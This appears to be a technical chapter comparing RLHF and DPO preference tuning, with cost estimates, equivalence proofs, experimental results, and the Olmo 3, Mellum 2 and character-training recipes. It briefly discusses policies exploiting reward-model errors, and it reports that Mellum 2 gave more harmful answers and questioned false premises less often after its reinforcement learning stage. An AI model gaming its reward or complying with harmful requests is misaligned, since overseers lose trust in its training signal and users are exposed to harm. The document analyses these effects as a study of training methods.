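RLHF and DPO use preference pairs differently. RLHF fits an explicit reward model, which can score any answer, including one that nobody has compared with another. DPO's reward is implicit in the policy's own probabilities. RLHF then trains the policy on new answers it generates during training, while DPO trains it on a fixed set of pairs. RLHF has to estimate its gradient from a sample of the new answers, whereas DPO can compute the gradient of its loss exactly for any batch of pairs.

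RLHF and DPO also control drift differently. RLHF discourages drift throughout training by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer it samples. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces its constraint only at the ideal solution and doesn't restrict the policy before it gets there, which they give as one reason DPO overfits more easily than PPO.

Developers can make these choices separately. Online DPO uses fresh answers without a policy gradient, and ordinary DPO can train on pairs labeled by an explicit reward model. PPO and offline DPO differ in several of these choices at once, so when an experiment compares them, it is hard to tell which choice caused any difference in results.

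### What each method costs

Developers usually compare the methods' computing requirements by counting the models each must hold in memory during training. PPO needs four: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. GRPO drops the value model. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and the developer can keep the reference model out of memory during training by calculating its log-probabilities in advance.

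The count alone is misleading, because a model in training takes far more memory than a frozen one. With common settings for AdamW, each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes for the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's records, while a frozen parameter takes about 2. If every model has 8 billion parameters, the rough totals are:

| Method | Models in memory | Models being trained | Approximate memory |
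|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 4 | 2 | 288 GB |
| GRPO with a learned reward model | 3 | 1 | 160 GB |
| DPO | 2 | 1 | 144 GB |
| DPO with cached reference values | 1 | 1 | 128 GB |

These totals leave out the memory for processing and generating text. PPO needs much more memory than the other methods because it also trains a value model. On this estimate, GRPO needs only about 11% more than DPO, and caching the reference values reduces DPO's total by about 11%. Lambert's figure of a 50% saving from caching seems to apply when the weights take up most of the memory, such as when the developer trains only a small set of added weights. The models can also differ in size, as in InstructGPT, whose reward model was far smaller than its largest policy.

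GRPO and DPO differ more in training time than in memory. In GRPO, the model has to generate several answers to every prompt, one token at a time, before each update. In Li's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a GRPO run used about eight times as many GPU-hours as a DPO run.

RLHF also has more parts that can go wrong. In *The Post-Training Frontier*, a 2026 set of Stanford lecture slides, Archit Sharma lists the difficulty of fitting a value function, slow sampling and sensitivity to settings. Sharma calls RLHF very effective when tuned well, but expensive and "tricky to get right", and describes DPO as simple and effective, with similar properties, but notes that it doesn't use online data. Sharma helped develop DPO, which makes the concession about online data somewhat more credible.

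### When both methods give the same policy

Rafailov and colleagues' proof says that DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution. It depends on several conditions:

- Raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The reference model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability.
- The policy is flexible enough to represent the best distribution over answers, and the reward model is flexible enough to represent the true reward.
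- The data contain enough comparisons to determine how every answer scores relative to every other.
- Both training runs use the same effective beta and reach their best solution.

The condition about comparisons is the least realistic. If raters have compared A with B and B with C, the Bradley-Terry model also gives the gap between A and C. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a graph in which each answer is a point and each comparison is a line. Two policies that agree on every compared pair are guaranteed to agree on the whole distribution only if the lines connect all the points. A typical preference dataset has one pair per prompt, which connects two answers and leaves every other possible answer isolated.

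Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that any policy that is ideal for RLHF, given a reward model fitted to the pairs, also minimizes the DPO loss. The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with implicit rewards in place of scores, so a reward that fits the pairs as well as possible corresponds to a policy that does too. DPO therefore doesn't avoid the errors of reward models. If RLHF can exploit a mistake in the fitted reward, the resulting policy also minimizes the DPO loss.

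The reverse isn't true. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain a single comparison, in which A beat B:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reference model gives A and B the same probability, so the DPO loss simplifies to

loss = log(1 + (π(B) / π(A))^β)

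If answer A is preferred to answer B, the DPO loss for that pair is zero whenever the policy gives B a probability of zero and A a probability above zero. The loss doesn't include a third answer, C, so the policy can give C 90% of its probability even though nobody has judged it. RLHF can't produce this policy if the reference model gives C a probability of zero, because RLHF's best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a finite factor that depends on the reward.

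The zero simplifies the example, since a language model gives every answer at least a tiny probability. Suppose instead that the reference model gives A and B 49.5% each and C 1%. The reward model was trained only on A and B, and scores them 4 and 0. If it scores C at 1, RLHF with a beta of 1 gives C a probability of 0.1%. But if it wrongly scores C at 10, RLHF gives C 89%. So RLHF can fail in the same way, though it has two protections that DPO lacks. The reward model may score C correctly, and a larger beta limits the damage if it doesn't. Raising beta to 2 cuts C's probability from 89% to 26%. With DPO, C's probability doesn't affect the loss at any beta.

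The example also shows only what the DPO loss permits, and training may not produce that result. If each answer had its own parameter, gradient descent would raise A's, lower B's and leave C's unchanged. Since A and B start out equally probable, C's probability would never rise. But in a neural network, the same weights affect all the answers, so an update based on A and B can also make C more probable.

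Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO using small neural networks, with eight prompts and eight possible answers to each. The preference pairs covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered, incorrect answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. This is fair evidence that DPO can raise the probability of uncovered answers in training, but it doesn't show how often that happens in a language model, where similar answers share far more structure than eight arbitrary labels do.

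### Does the best policy have to prefer the chosen answer?

Yang and colleagues claim that the equivalence needs a further condition: RLHF's best policy must itself give the human-preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This can fail because the best policy depends on the reference model as well as on the reward:

log(π\*(chosen) / π\*(rejected)) = log(π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected)) + (r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β

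Suppose raters prefer the warm reply over the blunt one for the nervous speaker, with a reward gap of 1, and beta is 0.1. The reward gap then adds 10 to the natural log of the ratio of the warm reply's probability to the blunt reply's. If that log was −20 under the reference model, it is −10 under RLHF's optimal policy, so the blunt reply is still about 22,000 times as probable as the warm one.

According to Yang and colleagues, DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if the left-hand side is positive for every pair in the data. When it isn't, they argue, RLHF stops at −10 because going further would cause too much drift, but the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy moves towards the warm reply. The policy can also get stuck along the way. At −5, it has improved so much on the reference model that its loss is low and its updates are weak, but it is still more likely to give the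 blunt reply.

The "only if" in this claim seems too strong. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the algebra behind DPO works whichever answer the best policy favours. The two methods give different results because Yang and colleagues assume that every label for a pair favours the same reply. If raters chose the warm reply 73% of the time, as a reward gap of 1 implies, and the data recorded those disagreements, the DPO loss would be lowest at −10, where RLHF stops. If every label favoured the warm reply, DPO would keep pushing past −10. With a neutral reference model, RLHF would stop at +10 and the new condition would hold, but DPO would still push past that point. One-sided labels cause the difference in both cases, and a reward model fitted to them would have the same problem.

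The result is more useful as a warning about the reference model. Even when DPO matches RLHF perfectly, neither method guarantees that the preferred answer will be more probable than the rejected one. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct with a beta of 0.1.

That figure probably overstates the problem. The average contribution from the reward was only 0.20, which implies an average reward gap of 0.02. Under Bradley-Terry, raters would then choose the preferred answer only 50.5% of the time, so the rewards are probably on too small a scale for this formula. The reference model's log-probability differences, by contrast, had a standard deviation of about 47. Much of that spread may come from length, since longer answers have lower total log-probabilities. A model can therefore give a short rejected answer a higher total than a long chosen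 one without preferring worse answers in any useful sense.

Yang and colleagues also tested deliberately bad reference models, which they made by running SFT on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. Running DPO on the remaining pairs then gave length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. Their own method, *constrained preference optimization* (CPO), adds a margin to the DPO loss and reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. With the ordinary Llama model as the reference, CPO led DPO by only 1.5 points (26.6% to 25.1%), though an older judge model scored that comparison. The experiments suggest that a margin helps when the reference model is poor. They include no RLHF run, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning would have done better from the same starting point.

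### Experiments with PPO and DPO

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did slightly better than PPO at summarization. Xu and colleagues concluded the opposite a year later. They had noticed that DPO models often did best on academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude, the most successful products, used PPO. They suspected that academic researchers weren't using PPO well, and looked for the settings that affected its performance.

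Three changes helped PPO most. The first was normalizing the advantages, or rescaling them so that a batch with unusually large rewards doesn't cause an unusually large update. The second was using large batches, which make the gradient estimate less noisy. The third was slowly updating the reference model as a moving average of the policy's past weights, so that the penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it eventually moves. Xu and colleagues report that, with these changes, PPO beat DPO in every experiment, across dialogue and programming tasks and models of up to 34 billion parameters.

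A 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues reprints one of these results from the same 2024 experiment, so it doesn't add independent evidence. GPT-4 compared the two models' answers on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The reported figures are 42 for PPO wins, 30 for DPO wins and 28 for ties. Leaving out the ties, PPO won 58% of the time. If the figures are counts from 100 comparisons, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five if the models were equally good. If they are percentages of a much larger sample, PPO's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is still modest.

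The most impressive result in Xu and colleagues' paper compares PPO with an earlier system, AlphaCode, rather than with DPO. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% of problems when it could generate 1,000 programs and submit ten. AlphaCode, with 41 billion parameters, had previously solved 16.4%. The two systems differed in much more than their preference training, so the six-point gain can't be credited to PPO alone.

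Another of their experiments helps to explain when DPO falls behind. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, to build preference pairs in which the chosen answer was the more helpful one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Starting from a model that had been through SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, they found that DPO's results depended heavily on how closely the model's own answers resembled those in the preference data, and improved when the two were made more similar.

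Lambert cites a second comparison from 2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* by Ivison and colleagues, which also trained models with both methods on controlled data. He reads this and similar studies as showing that DPO methods are "a hair behind". Zeng and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning appears to be necessary to get the most out of a model. Their co-author Stefano Ermon also helped develop DPO, so the conclusion isn't partisan, but it rests mainly on Xu and colleagues' experiments with offline DPO.

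Newer evidence weakens that conclusion. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues trained DPO on answers newly sampled from the model. This version beat GRPO on one chat test and lost on the other, and both did far better than offline DPO. They tested only one 8-billion-parameter model, so policy gradients could still have a small advantage in other settings. But in their results, using fresh answers closed most of the large gap between offline DPO and RLHF without a policy gradient.

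### Why RLHF might do better

#### Fresh answers cover more ground

The theoretical argument for online training concerns *coverage*. Let μ(y | x) be the probability that the process that produced the dataset would write answer y. Coverage compares a policy with that process:

average of π(y | x) / μ(y | x), over answers drawn from π

A policy that always gives an answer the dataset's writers would produce one time in 1,000 has a value of 1,000. A value near 1 means the dataset contains many answers like the ones the policy writes.

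Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues about when each approach is guaranteed to find the best policy. An offline method such as DPO needs a dataset that covers the answers of every possible policy, while an online method such as PPO needs coverage only of the best policy's answers. The requirement for DPO is nearly impossible to meet with a language model, because some possible policy writes only a string of nonsense that no dataset would contain. The requirement for PPO is more realistic, because the dataset only has to include the kind of answers that a very good model would write.

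The theorem is about guarantees, and in practice DPO usually works well without full coverage. PPO benefits from sampling answers from the current policy, because it can apply the KL penalty to them and use whatever the reward model has learned that carries over to unfamiliar answers. These samples add no new information about human preferences, since the reward model was trained on the same pairs as DPO.

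*Hybrid preference optimization* (HyPO), which Raheja and Pochhi also describe, adds a KL penalty on newly written answers to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss on the fixed pairs + λ × KL divergence on new answers

It needs to generate answers but doesn't need a reward model to score them. Unlike the ordinary DPO loss, the added term would penalize a policy that moved most of its probability to C in the three-answer example.

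Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments support the coverage explanation better than the PPO comparisons do. The same reward model labelled the answers in every run, so better labels can't explain the large gain from refreshing the answers, though the reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher may account for some of it. *CroCo*'s Danish experiment, in which online training didn't help, is evidence against the coverage explanation.

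#### Explicit reward models may generalize better

DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model can fit the same pairs equally well but score a new answer differently. According to Yang and colleagues, a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues showed that the implicit reward generalizes significantly worse when answers differ from those in training. This would explain why, in the earlier example, a reward model might score C sensibly while DPO drifted towards it.

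One plausible reason is that the implicit reward is a sum of changes in token probabilities, so the same weights have to both represent which answer is better and generate the text. An explicit reward model takes in the whole answer and only has to produce a score. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Shi and colleagues, which found that DPO favours behaviours that are statistically easy to tell apart over those that people value. This fits the results of Curci and colleagues, who trained on pairs from two models. The tuned models became very good at telling chosen from rejected answers but did worse on benchmarks.

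A developer can test whether an explicit reward model judges the DPO-tuned model's answers more accurately than the implicit reward does. People label a few hundred pairs of those answers, and the developer counts how often each reward matches their labels. If the explicit model is clearly better, the developer could use it to label new pairs for another round of DPO, which would provide the advantage of a separate reward model without reinforcement learning.

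#### Judging may be easier than writing

If the reward model has no information beyond the preference pairs, it should at best preserve what they contain, and DPO should do just as well by using the pairs directly. In 2025, Swamy and colleagues proposed a further explanation for why RLHF can still do better, based on the idea that judging an answer is often easier than producing one.

A simple rule can be easier to learn than the behaviour it rewards. For the nervous speaker's question, a reward model might need only a modest number of comparisons to learn that raters like replies that acknowledge stress and give a short plan, while a policy has to learn to write such replies in thousands of different situations. Once the reward model has learned the rule, reinforcement learning can train the policy on as many unlabelled prompts as the developer can afford, and focus the search on policies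 that do well under that rule. DPO has to learn the behaviour from the comparison pairs alone.

If this explanation is right, RLHF's advantage should shrink when writing a good answer is as easy as recognizing one, for example when the answer is a single word, and when the quality of an answer is very hard to judge. Guo and colleagues' experiment with a small PaLM model is consistent with the explanation, because a policy trained on labels from a judge of its own size still improved greatly on the SFT model it started from. But a stronger judge improved it much more, so the gap between judging and writing isn't the only thing that matters.

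These explanations depend on fresh answers, a separate scorer and plenty of prompts, not on the policy gradient itself. Online DPO can use all three, so the evidence for RLHF over offline DPO is considerably stronger than the evidence for policy gradients over every direct method.

### The case for direct methods

Lambert thinks most people should start with an offline direct method, even though he thinks reinforcement learning does slightly better. A DPO run is easy to repeat under nearly identical conditions. If two runs use the same settings but different preference pairs, a difference in the results probably comes from the pairs. In RLHF, the difference could also come from the reward model or from the answers the policy happened to sample.

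The difference in compute matters because data usually has a larger effect than the algorithm. With the compute of one GRPO run in Li's experiments, a developer could use DPO to test about eight versions of the dataset, for instance with different prompt mixtures or judges. If the best version improves the model by more than the small difference between DPO and PPO, DPO has produced the better model.

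Direct methods have also worked at large scale. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. However, both models are from 2024, and their developers' choice doesn't show that PPO would have done worse.

Lambert expects that developers who have built reinforcement learning systems to train reasoning models will increasingly use those systems for preference tuning too. A major reason to use DPO is that it avoids the work of setting up such a system. For a team that already runs RLVR, adding a reward model takes much less work. The remaining drawbacks are generation time and the risk of over-optimizing the reward model's score.

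### A decision procedure

The choice depends mostly on the data, the quality of the scorer, the available compute and how much the model's behavior has to change. A developer can try the methods from least to most expensive and stop once the model is good enough.

1. **Run offline DPO first.** If there are preference pairs, train on them with a small search over learning rates. If there are only single ratings, use KTO. When other models wrote the answers, run SFT on the chosen ones first, or generate new pairs from the starting model. This gives a baseline that any more expensive method has to beat.

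2. **Test the scorer on the tuned model's answers.** Have people compare a few hundred pairs of new answers, with at least two people judging each pair. If the reward model or judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, it is probably good enough for online training. If it does much worse, improve it or collect more human comparisons.

3. **Estimate how much there is to gain.** Take the DPO model, sample 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, and let the scorer pick the best. Then have people compare the picks with the model's ordinary answers. If they clearly prefer the picks, the model can already write better answers than it usually does, and online training can make them more common. If they see no difference, the scorer may be too weak to help, or the model may not be able to write anything better. In the latter case it needs more SFT or examples from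 a stronger model.

4. **Consider how far the model has to move.** Making replies warmer or shorter is a small change, and a fixed dataset can easily contain the right kind of answer. Teaching a model to hold a long tutoring conversation may take it far from anything in the dataset, and the pairs will become less relevant as it learns. The further it has to go, the stronger the case for fresh answers.

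5. **Choose the online method by compute and existing tools.** Semi-online DPO is the natural next step from offline DPO, since it reuses the same loss and can generate answers in large batches. RLOO or GRPO makes sense if the team already has a reinforcement learning system, or if the scorer's exact scores contain useful information that DPO would discard. PPO needs a stronger reason, because its value model roughly doubles the memory for training. A team with a well-tuned PPO setup already has one.

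Each comparison should use a judge that was not used in training and give the methods equal compute. Otherwise the online method will tend to look better simply because it has trained longer against the scorer used to evaluate it.

For the nervous speaker's question, the procedure would probably end at the first step. Most instruction-tuned models can already write both the warm reply and the blunt one, and a modest set of preference pairs is enough to make the warm one more common.

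## Placing the preference stage in a full training recipe

Preference tuning usually goes between SFT and RLVR. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) writes that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgement. Real recipes divide the work less cleanly. For example, Olmo 3, one of the best documented, uses its preference pairs largely to improve reasoning, and its reinforcement learning stage rewards good conversation as well as correct answers.

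### Olmo 3's three stages

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in late 2025 along with the data, code and checkpoints from every stage, so outsiders can see what each stage did. There are two main versions. Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* gives these dataset sizes for the 7-billion-parameter models:

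| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---:|---:|
| SFT | 2.27 million examples | 2.15 million examples |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | 260,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | 105,000 prompts | 172,000 prompts |

SFT ran for two epochs and DPO for one. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint instead of the pretrained model, which raised its average on ten tests from 44.5 to 47.8 without making its answers noticeably longer. The reinforcement learning stage used a version of GRPO with no KL penalty, so its objective didn't keep the policy close to the DPO model.

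That last stage combines RLVR with scores from a judge model. About 20% of Think's prompts and 29% of Instruct's are general chat, which a program can't check, so Qwen3 32B scores the responses from 0 to 1. If the prompt comes with a reference answer, the judge compares the response with it. Otherwise, the score depends only on the judge's rating of the response, so a small amount of preference tuning continues inside the reinforcement learning stage.

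The 32-billion-parameter models scored as follows after each stage:

| Test | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
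| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO accounts for most of Think's improvement in coding and all of its improvement in chat. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement in following precise instructions, an ability DPO had slightly weakened. It also reversed part of the chat gain in both models.

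After the first release, the Olmo team extended Think's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, and its chat performance fell further. Its AIME 2025 score rose to 78.1 and its IFBench score to 68.1, but its AlpacaEval score fell to 69.1, the same as after SFT. Repeated runs of AlpacaEval differ by only about 1.2 points, so the drop is unlikely to be noise. The maths and coding gains survived, so the longer run didn't undo everything the model had learned from DPO. But a developer who cares about chat should measure it again after the last stage, because gains from an earlier preference stage may not last.

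DPO also used by far the least compute of any stage. For the 32B Think model, each SFT run took 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,200 GPU-hours, while a DPO run took at most about 1,150 GPU-hours. The reinforcement learning extension alone took 224 GPUs for 21 days, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly as much as 100 DPO runs.

### What DPO added that more SFT did not

The Olmo team tested whether DPO's gains came from the new answers in its dataset, in which case the model could have learned just as much by imitating them. The test used a development version of the 7B Think model and the team's delta-learning pairs, which set Qwen3 32B's answers against Qwen3 0.6B's.

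| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

More SFT on the chosen answers made the model worse on every test. Preference tuning on the same answers, paired with bad ones, raised the average score, although it lowered the IFEval score even more than the extra SFT did.

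*Olmo 3* conjectures that the chosen answers were weaker than the examples the model had already imitated. Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on these tests, far above the checkpoint, but even a strong model writes some bad answers, and the two datasets had different filters. For much of the SFT data, the team had kept only answers that passed a check, such as a set of code tests. They didn't check the chosen DPO answers for correctness. A wrong solution from Qwen3 32B is bad to imitate, but it may still be better reasoned than one from a model one-fiftieth the size.

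The team also tested whether DPO had taught the model to solve new problems or only to solve more reliably those it could already solve sometimes. They used *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If DPO only improved reliability, the DPO and SFT models' scores would converge as k grew. On two years of AIME problems, the DPO model stayed ahead up to k = 32. In *Sequent-Prover*, by contrast, the SFT and DPO models eventually solved nearly the same set of problems. The Olmo result is weak evidence of new ability because AIME has only 30 problems a year and 32 attempts may be too few for the SFT model to catch up.

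### Why DPO comes before reinforcement learning

The improvement in pass@k is one reason to run DPO before GRPO. If the model solves more problems at least once in a group of attempts, fewer groups have identical rewards, so GRPO has more to learn from.

The Olmo team tested whether the DPO stage was still useful when reinforcement learning followed it. They ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7B Think model from both the SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint.

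| Stages | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points to the average, reinforcement learning alone added 1.8, and the two together added 4.0. The gains nearly add up, so the model seems to learn mostly different things from each stage. On tests where reinforcement learning didn't help, such as AlpacaEval, the model that had DPO first kept its lead throughout. On the OMEGA maths test, which the reinforcement learning data targeted directly, final scores were about the same with or without DPO first.

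Each score comes from a single evaluation run, so differences of about a point on individual tests mean little. The DPO model ended up ahead of the SFT model after reinforcement learning, even though its token choices had been less random, which might have been expected to hold back that training.

The experiment doesn't include DPO after reinforcement learning. That order may be worth trying because reinforcement learning lowered the 32B models' chat scores, but a fixed set of pairs written by other models could pull the policy away from what it had just learned. Putting the preferences inside the reinforcement learning stage, as DeepSeek R1's developers did, avoids that problem.

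Olmo's judge-scored chat prompts serve a similar purpose. When the team trained a 7B model only to follow precise instructions, its IFEval score rose but its AlpacaEval score fell. A model trained on the full mixture reached a similar IFEval score and kept a high AlpacaEval score. Judging by the later 32B runs, though, a mixture reduces this drop but doesn't reliably prevent it.

### Choosing a DPO model for the next stage

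The Instruct model was meant to give short answers, but the chosen answers in the preference data were often much longer than the rejected ones, so training on them would encourage longer answers. In a fifth of the pairs, the gap was more than about 540 tokens. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the Olmo team therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

This filtering lowered the DPO model's scores on maths tests, where writing more usually helps. The Olmo team released the more concise model anyway, because people who tried both almost always preferred it. After reinforcement learning, it also scored higher than the model trained on the unfiltered pairs. The team suggest this is because the 7B model was limited to about 8,000 tokens per answer during reinforcement learning, and a concise model could fit more useful reasoning within that limit. Reinforcement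 learning was also more stable when it started from the concise model.

The DPO checkpoint with the best scores isn't necessarily the best starting point for reinforcement learning. The team ran reinforcement learning from two DPO checkpoints, one with the highest average score and one that scored slightly lower but gave better answers when people tried it. DPO takes little compute, so a developer can produce several candidates, but each extra reinforcement learning run takes a lot. A short run from each candidate is a sensible compromise.

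Upgrading the preference data did not automatically improve the Instruct model either. Training on the older OLMo 2 preference data raised an early SFT checkpoint's average score from 51.9 to 55.5. Switching to a newer judge and stronger models to write the answers gave 55.4, because nearly every answer was now good and the chosen and rejected ones were too similar. Adding weaker models to the pool raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4. Combining these judged pairs with delta-learning pairs raised it to 60.4.

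### Earlier recipes with a preference stage

Olmo 3 runs SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, an order it takes from Tülu 3, Ai2's 2024 recipe. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning covered only maths and instructions that a program could check, so DPO was the only stage that trained directly on comparisons of chat answers.

Meta post-trained Llama 3, also from 2024, in six repeated rounds instead. In each round, Meta collected new human comparisons, trained a reward model on them, used it to choose SFT examples by rejection sampling, and finished with DPO on pairs drawn from the comparisons. Many of the new answers came from the latest models, so the data stayed close to what the current policy produced, much as in iterative DPO. This process used no policy gradients but required continued human labelling.

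Preference tuning became less common when developers turned to reasoning models. According to *Olmo 3*, most of the recent open efforts to build these models left it out because developers saw it mainly as a way to match human taste. OpenThinker3 and s1 used only SFT. SmolLM3, from 2025, was an exception. It used SFT and then preference tuning, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Stopping there is reasonable for a team without the systems to run reinforcement learning. In the Olmo experiment above, SFT and DPO together scored slightly higher than SFT and reinforcement learning, at a fraction of the cost.

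### Leaving the preference stage out

Mellum 2, a coding model that JetBrains released in May 2026, goes straight from SFT to RLVR. It has 12 billion parameters and uses 2.5 billion of them for each token. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) say they didn't use RLHF because a program can check the answer to every prompt in their reinforcement learning data. They therefore saw no need for a reward model, whose errors could obscure the useful signal.

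This is a good argument against using a reward model on coding and maths prompts, but not against DPO, which doesn't need a separate reward model. It also depends on choosing only prompts with checkable answers, which excludes many of the things people want from an assistant. Even Mellum 2 doesn't follow the rule completely, because its checking system includes a judge model for free-form answers.

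The reinforcement learning data has about 260,000 prompts, covering code, maths, tool use, precise instructions, reasoning and multiple-choice knowledge questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training ran for 500 steps for the Instruct version and 100 for the Thinking version. The Instruct version improved a great deal on tasks where programs checked the answers. Its average on two years of AIME problems rose from 29.9 to 41.7, and its score on a test of multi-step tool use from 43.1 to 66.3.

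Its results were less impressive elsewhere:

| Test | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: RL | Thinking: SFT | Thinking: RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| JetBrains's own comparison with Qwen2.5 7B (win rate) | 66.7 | 68.1 | 64.4 | 69.5 |
| MixEval (general questions) | 62.9 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 66.9 |
| BS-Bench (noticing false premises) | 24.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| HarmBench (harmful answers, lower is better) | 8.4 | 23.1 | 12.2 | 20.6 |

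On BS-Bench, two Qwen3.5 models of similar size scored between 56.9 and 70.0. Kojic and colleagues suspect that their training favors compliance. A program that checks whether code passes its tests doesn't reward the model for questioning the request.

A simple explanation for Mellum 2's rise in harmful answers is that the SFT data included examples of safe refusals but none of the six reinforcement learning categories did, so the model spent hundreds of steps being rewarded for completing tasks and never for declining one. With no KL penalty, little kept the model close to its earlier behaviour. The Mellum 2 report instead attributes the rise to the known tendency of "preference-optimization stages" to weaken refusals, but the model had no such stage. If the missing refusals are the cause, the remedy is to include safety prompts in the last stage, whatever kind of reward it uses.

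In an early run, the Instruct model also began to think aloud in its answers, repeatedly writing "wait", although it was meant to be brief. Correct answers in this style still earned full rewards, so Kojic and colleagues counted such words and reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many of them. Near the end of training, the average maths answer had 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 without the penalty. A hand-written rule works well for a fault this easy to count, while preference pairs are more useful for faults that a reader notices at once but can't reduce to a list of words, such as a condescending tone.

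These weaknesses don't make Mellum 2's recipe a mistake. JetBrains wanted a small model for programmers, and the model's win rate in the company's own comparison rose without a preference stage. There is no DPO version of Mellum 2 to compare it with, so nobody knows how many of the weaknesses a preference stage would have fixed. Leaving that stage out would be much riskier for a general assistant.

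### Training a character

*Character training* aims to shape a model's style, which is a side effect or a nuisance in all the recipes so far. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use it to give their assistants traits like curiosity and open-mindedness, but they don't disclose the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025). They started from released chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and gave each 11 different characters, including humorous, loving, nonchalant and deliberately malicious ones.

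The method has three steps:

1. **Write the traits.** A person writes about ten statements in the first person. One for the humorous character says that it isn't afraid to tease gently.
2. **Run DPO.** A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the statements and answers each prompt in character. Its answer is the chosen one. The model being trained answers the same prompt without seeing the statements, and its plain answer is the rejected one.
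3. **Run SFT on the model's own descriptions of itself.** The DPO model writes 10,000 answers to questions about its character and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. It then trains on all of them for one epoch.

For the nervous speaker's question, the loving character's chosen answer would look like the warm reply, while the nonchalant character's might look more like the blunt one. Each character's written traits determine which answer is better, rather than a general standard of quality.

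The DPO step used a beta of 0.1 and trained only a small set of added weights. It also included a KL penalty and a small SFT loss on the chosen answers, which make the model less likely to drift into bad text as DPO pushes the probabilities of the two answers apart. SFT came after DPO, the reverse of the usual order, because the starting models could already follow instructions and Maiya and colleagues wanted the model to fill in details of its character that the ten statements left out.

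Curci and colleagues warned that pairs from just two models can teach style instead of quality. Character training uses this effect deliberately, but it doesn't control which differences the student learns. The student may also pick up habits of GLM 4.5 Air that have nothing to do with the written traits. A useful control would be to have GLM 4.5 Air write both answers, one with the traits and one without.

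Models' descriptions of their own personalities match people's impressions only weakly, so Maiya and colleagues tested which traits models chose to adopt. They gave the model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one, without naming it, when answering an ordinary user's prompt. A judge then guessed which trait it had picked. From 25,000 of these choices, they calculated how strongly each model favoured each trait.

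Training strengthened the intended traits and weakened opposing ones. It also made the three models more alike, raising the average correlation between their trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. However, the judge was again GLM 4.5 Air, which may have been especially good at recognizing traits expressed in its own manner. A different judge, or a few hundred human judgements, would make the result more convincing.

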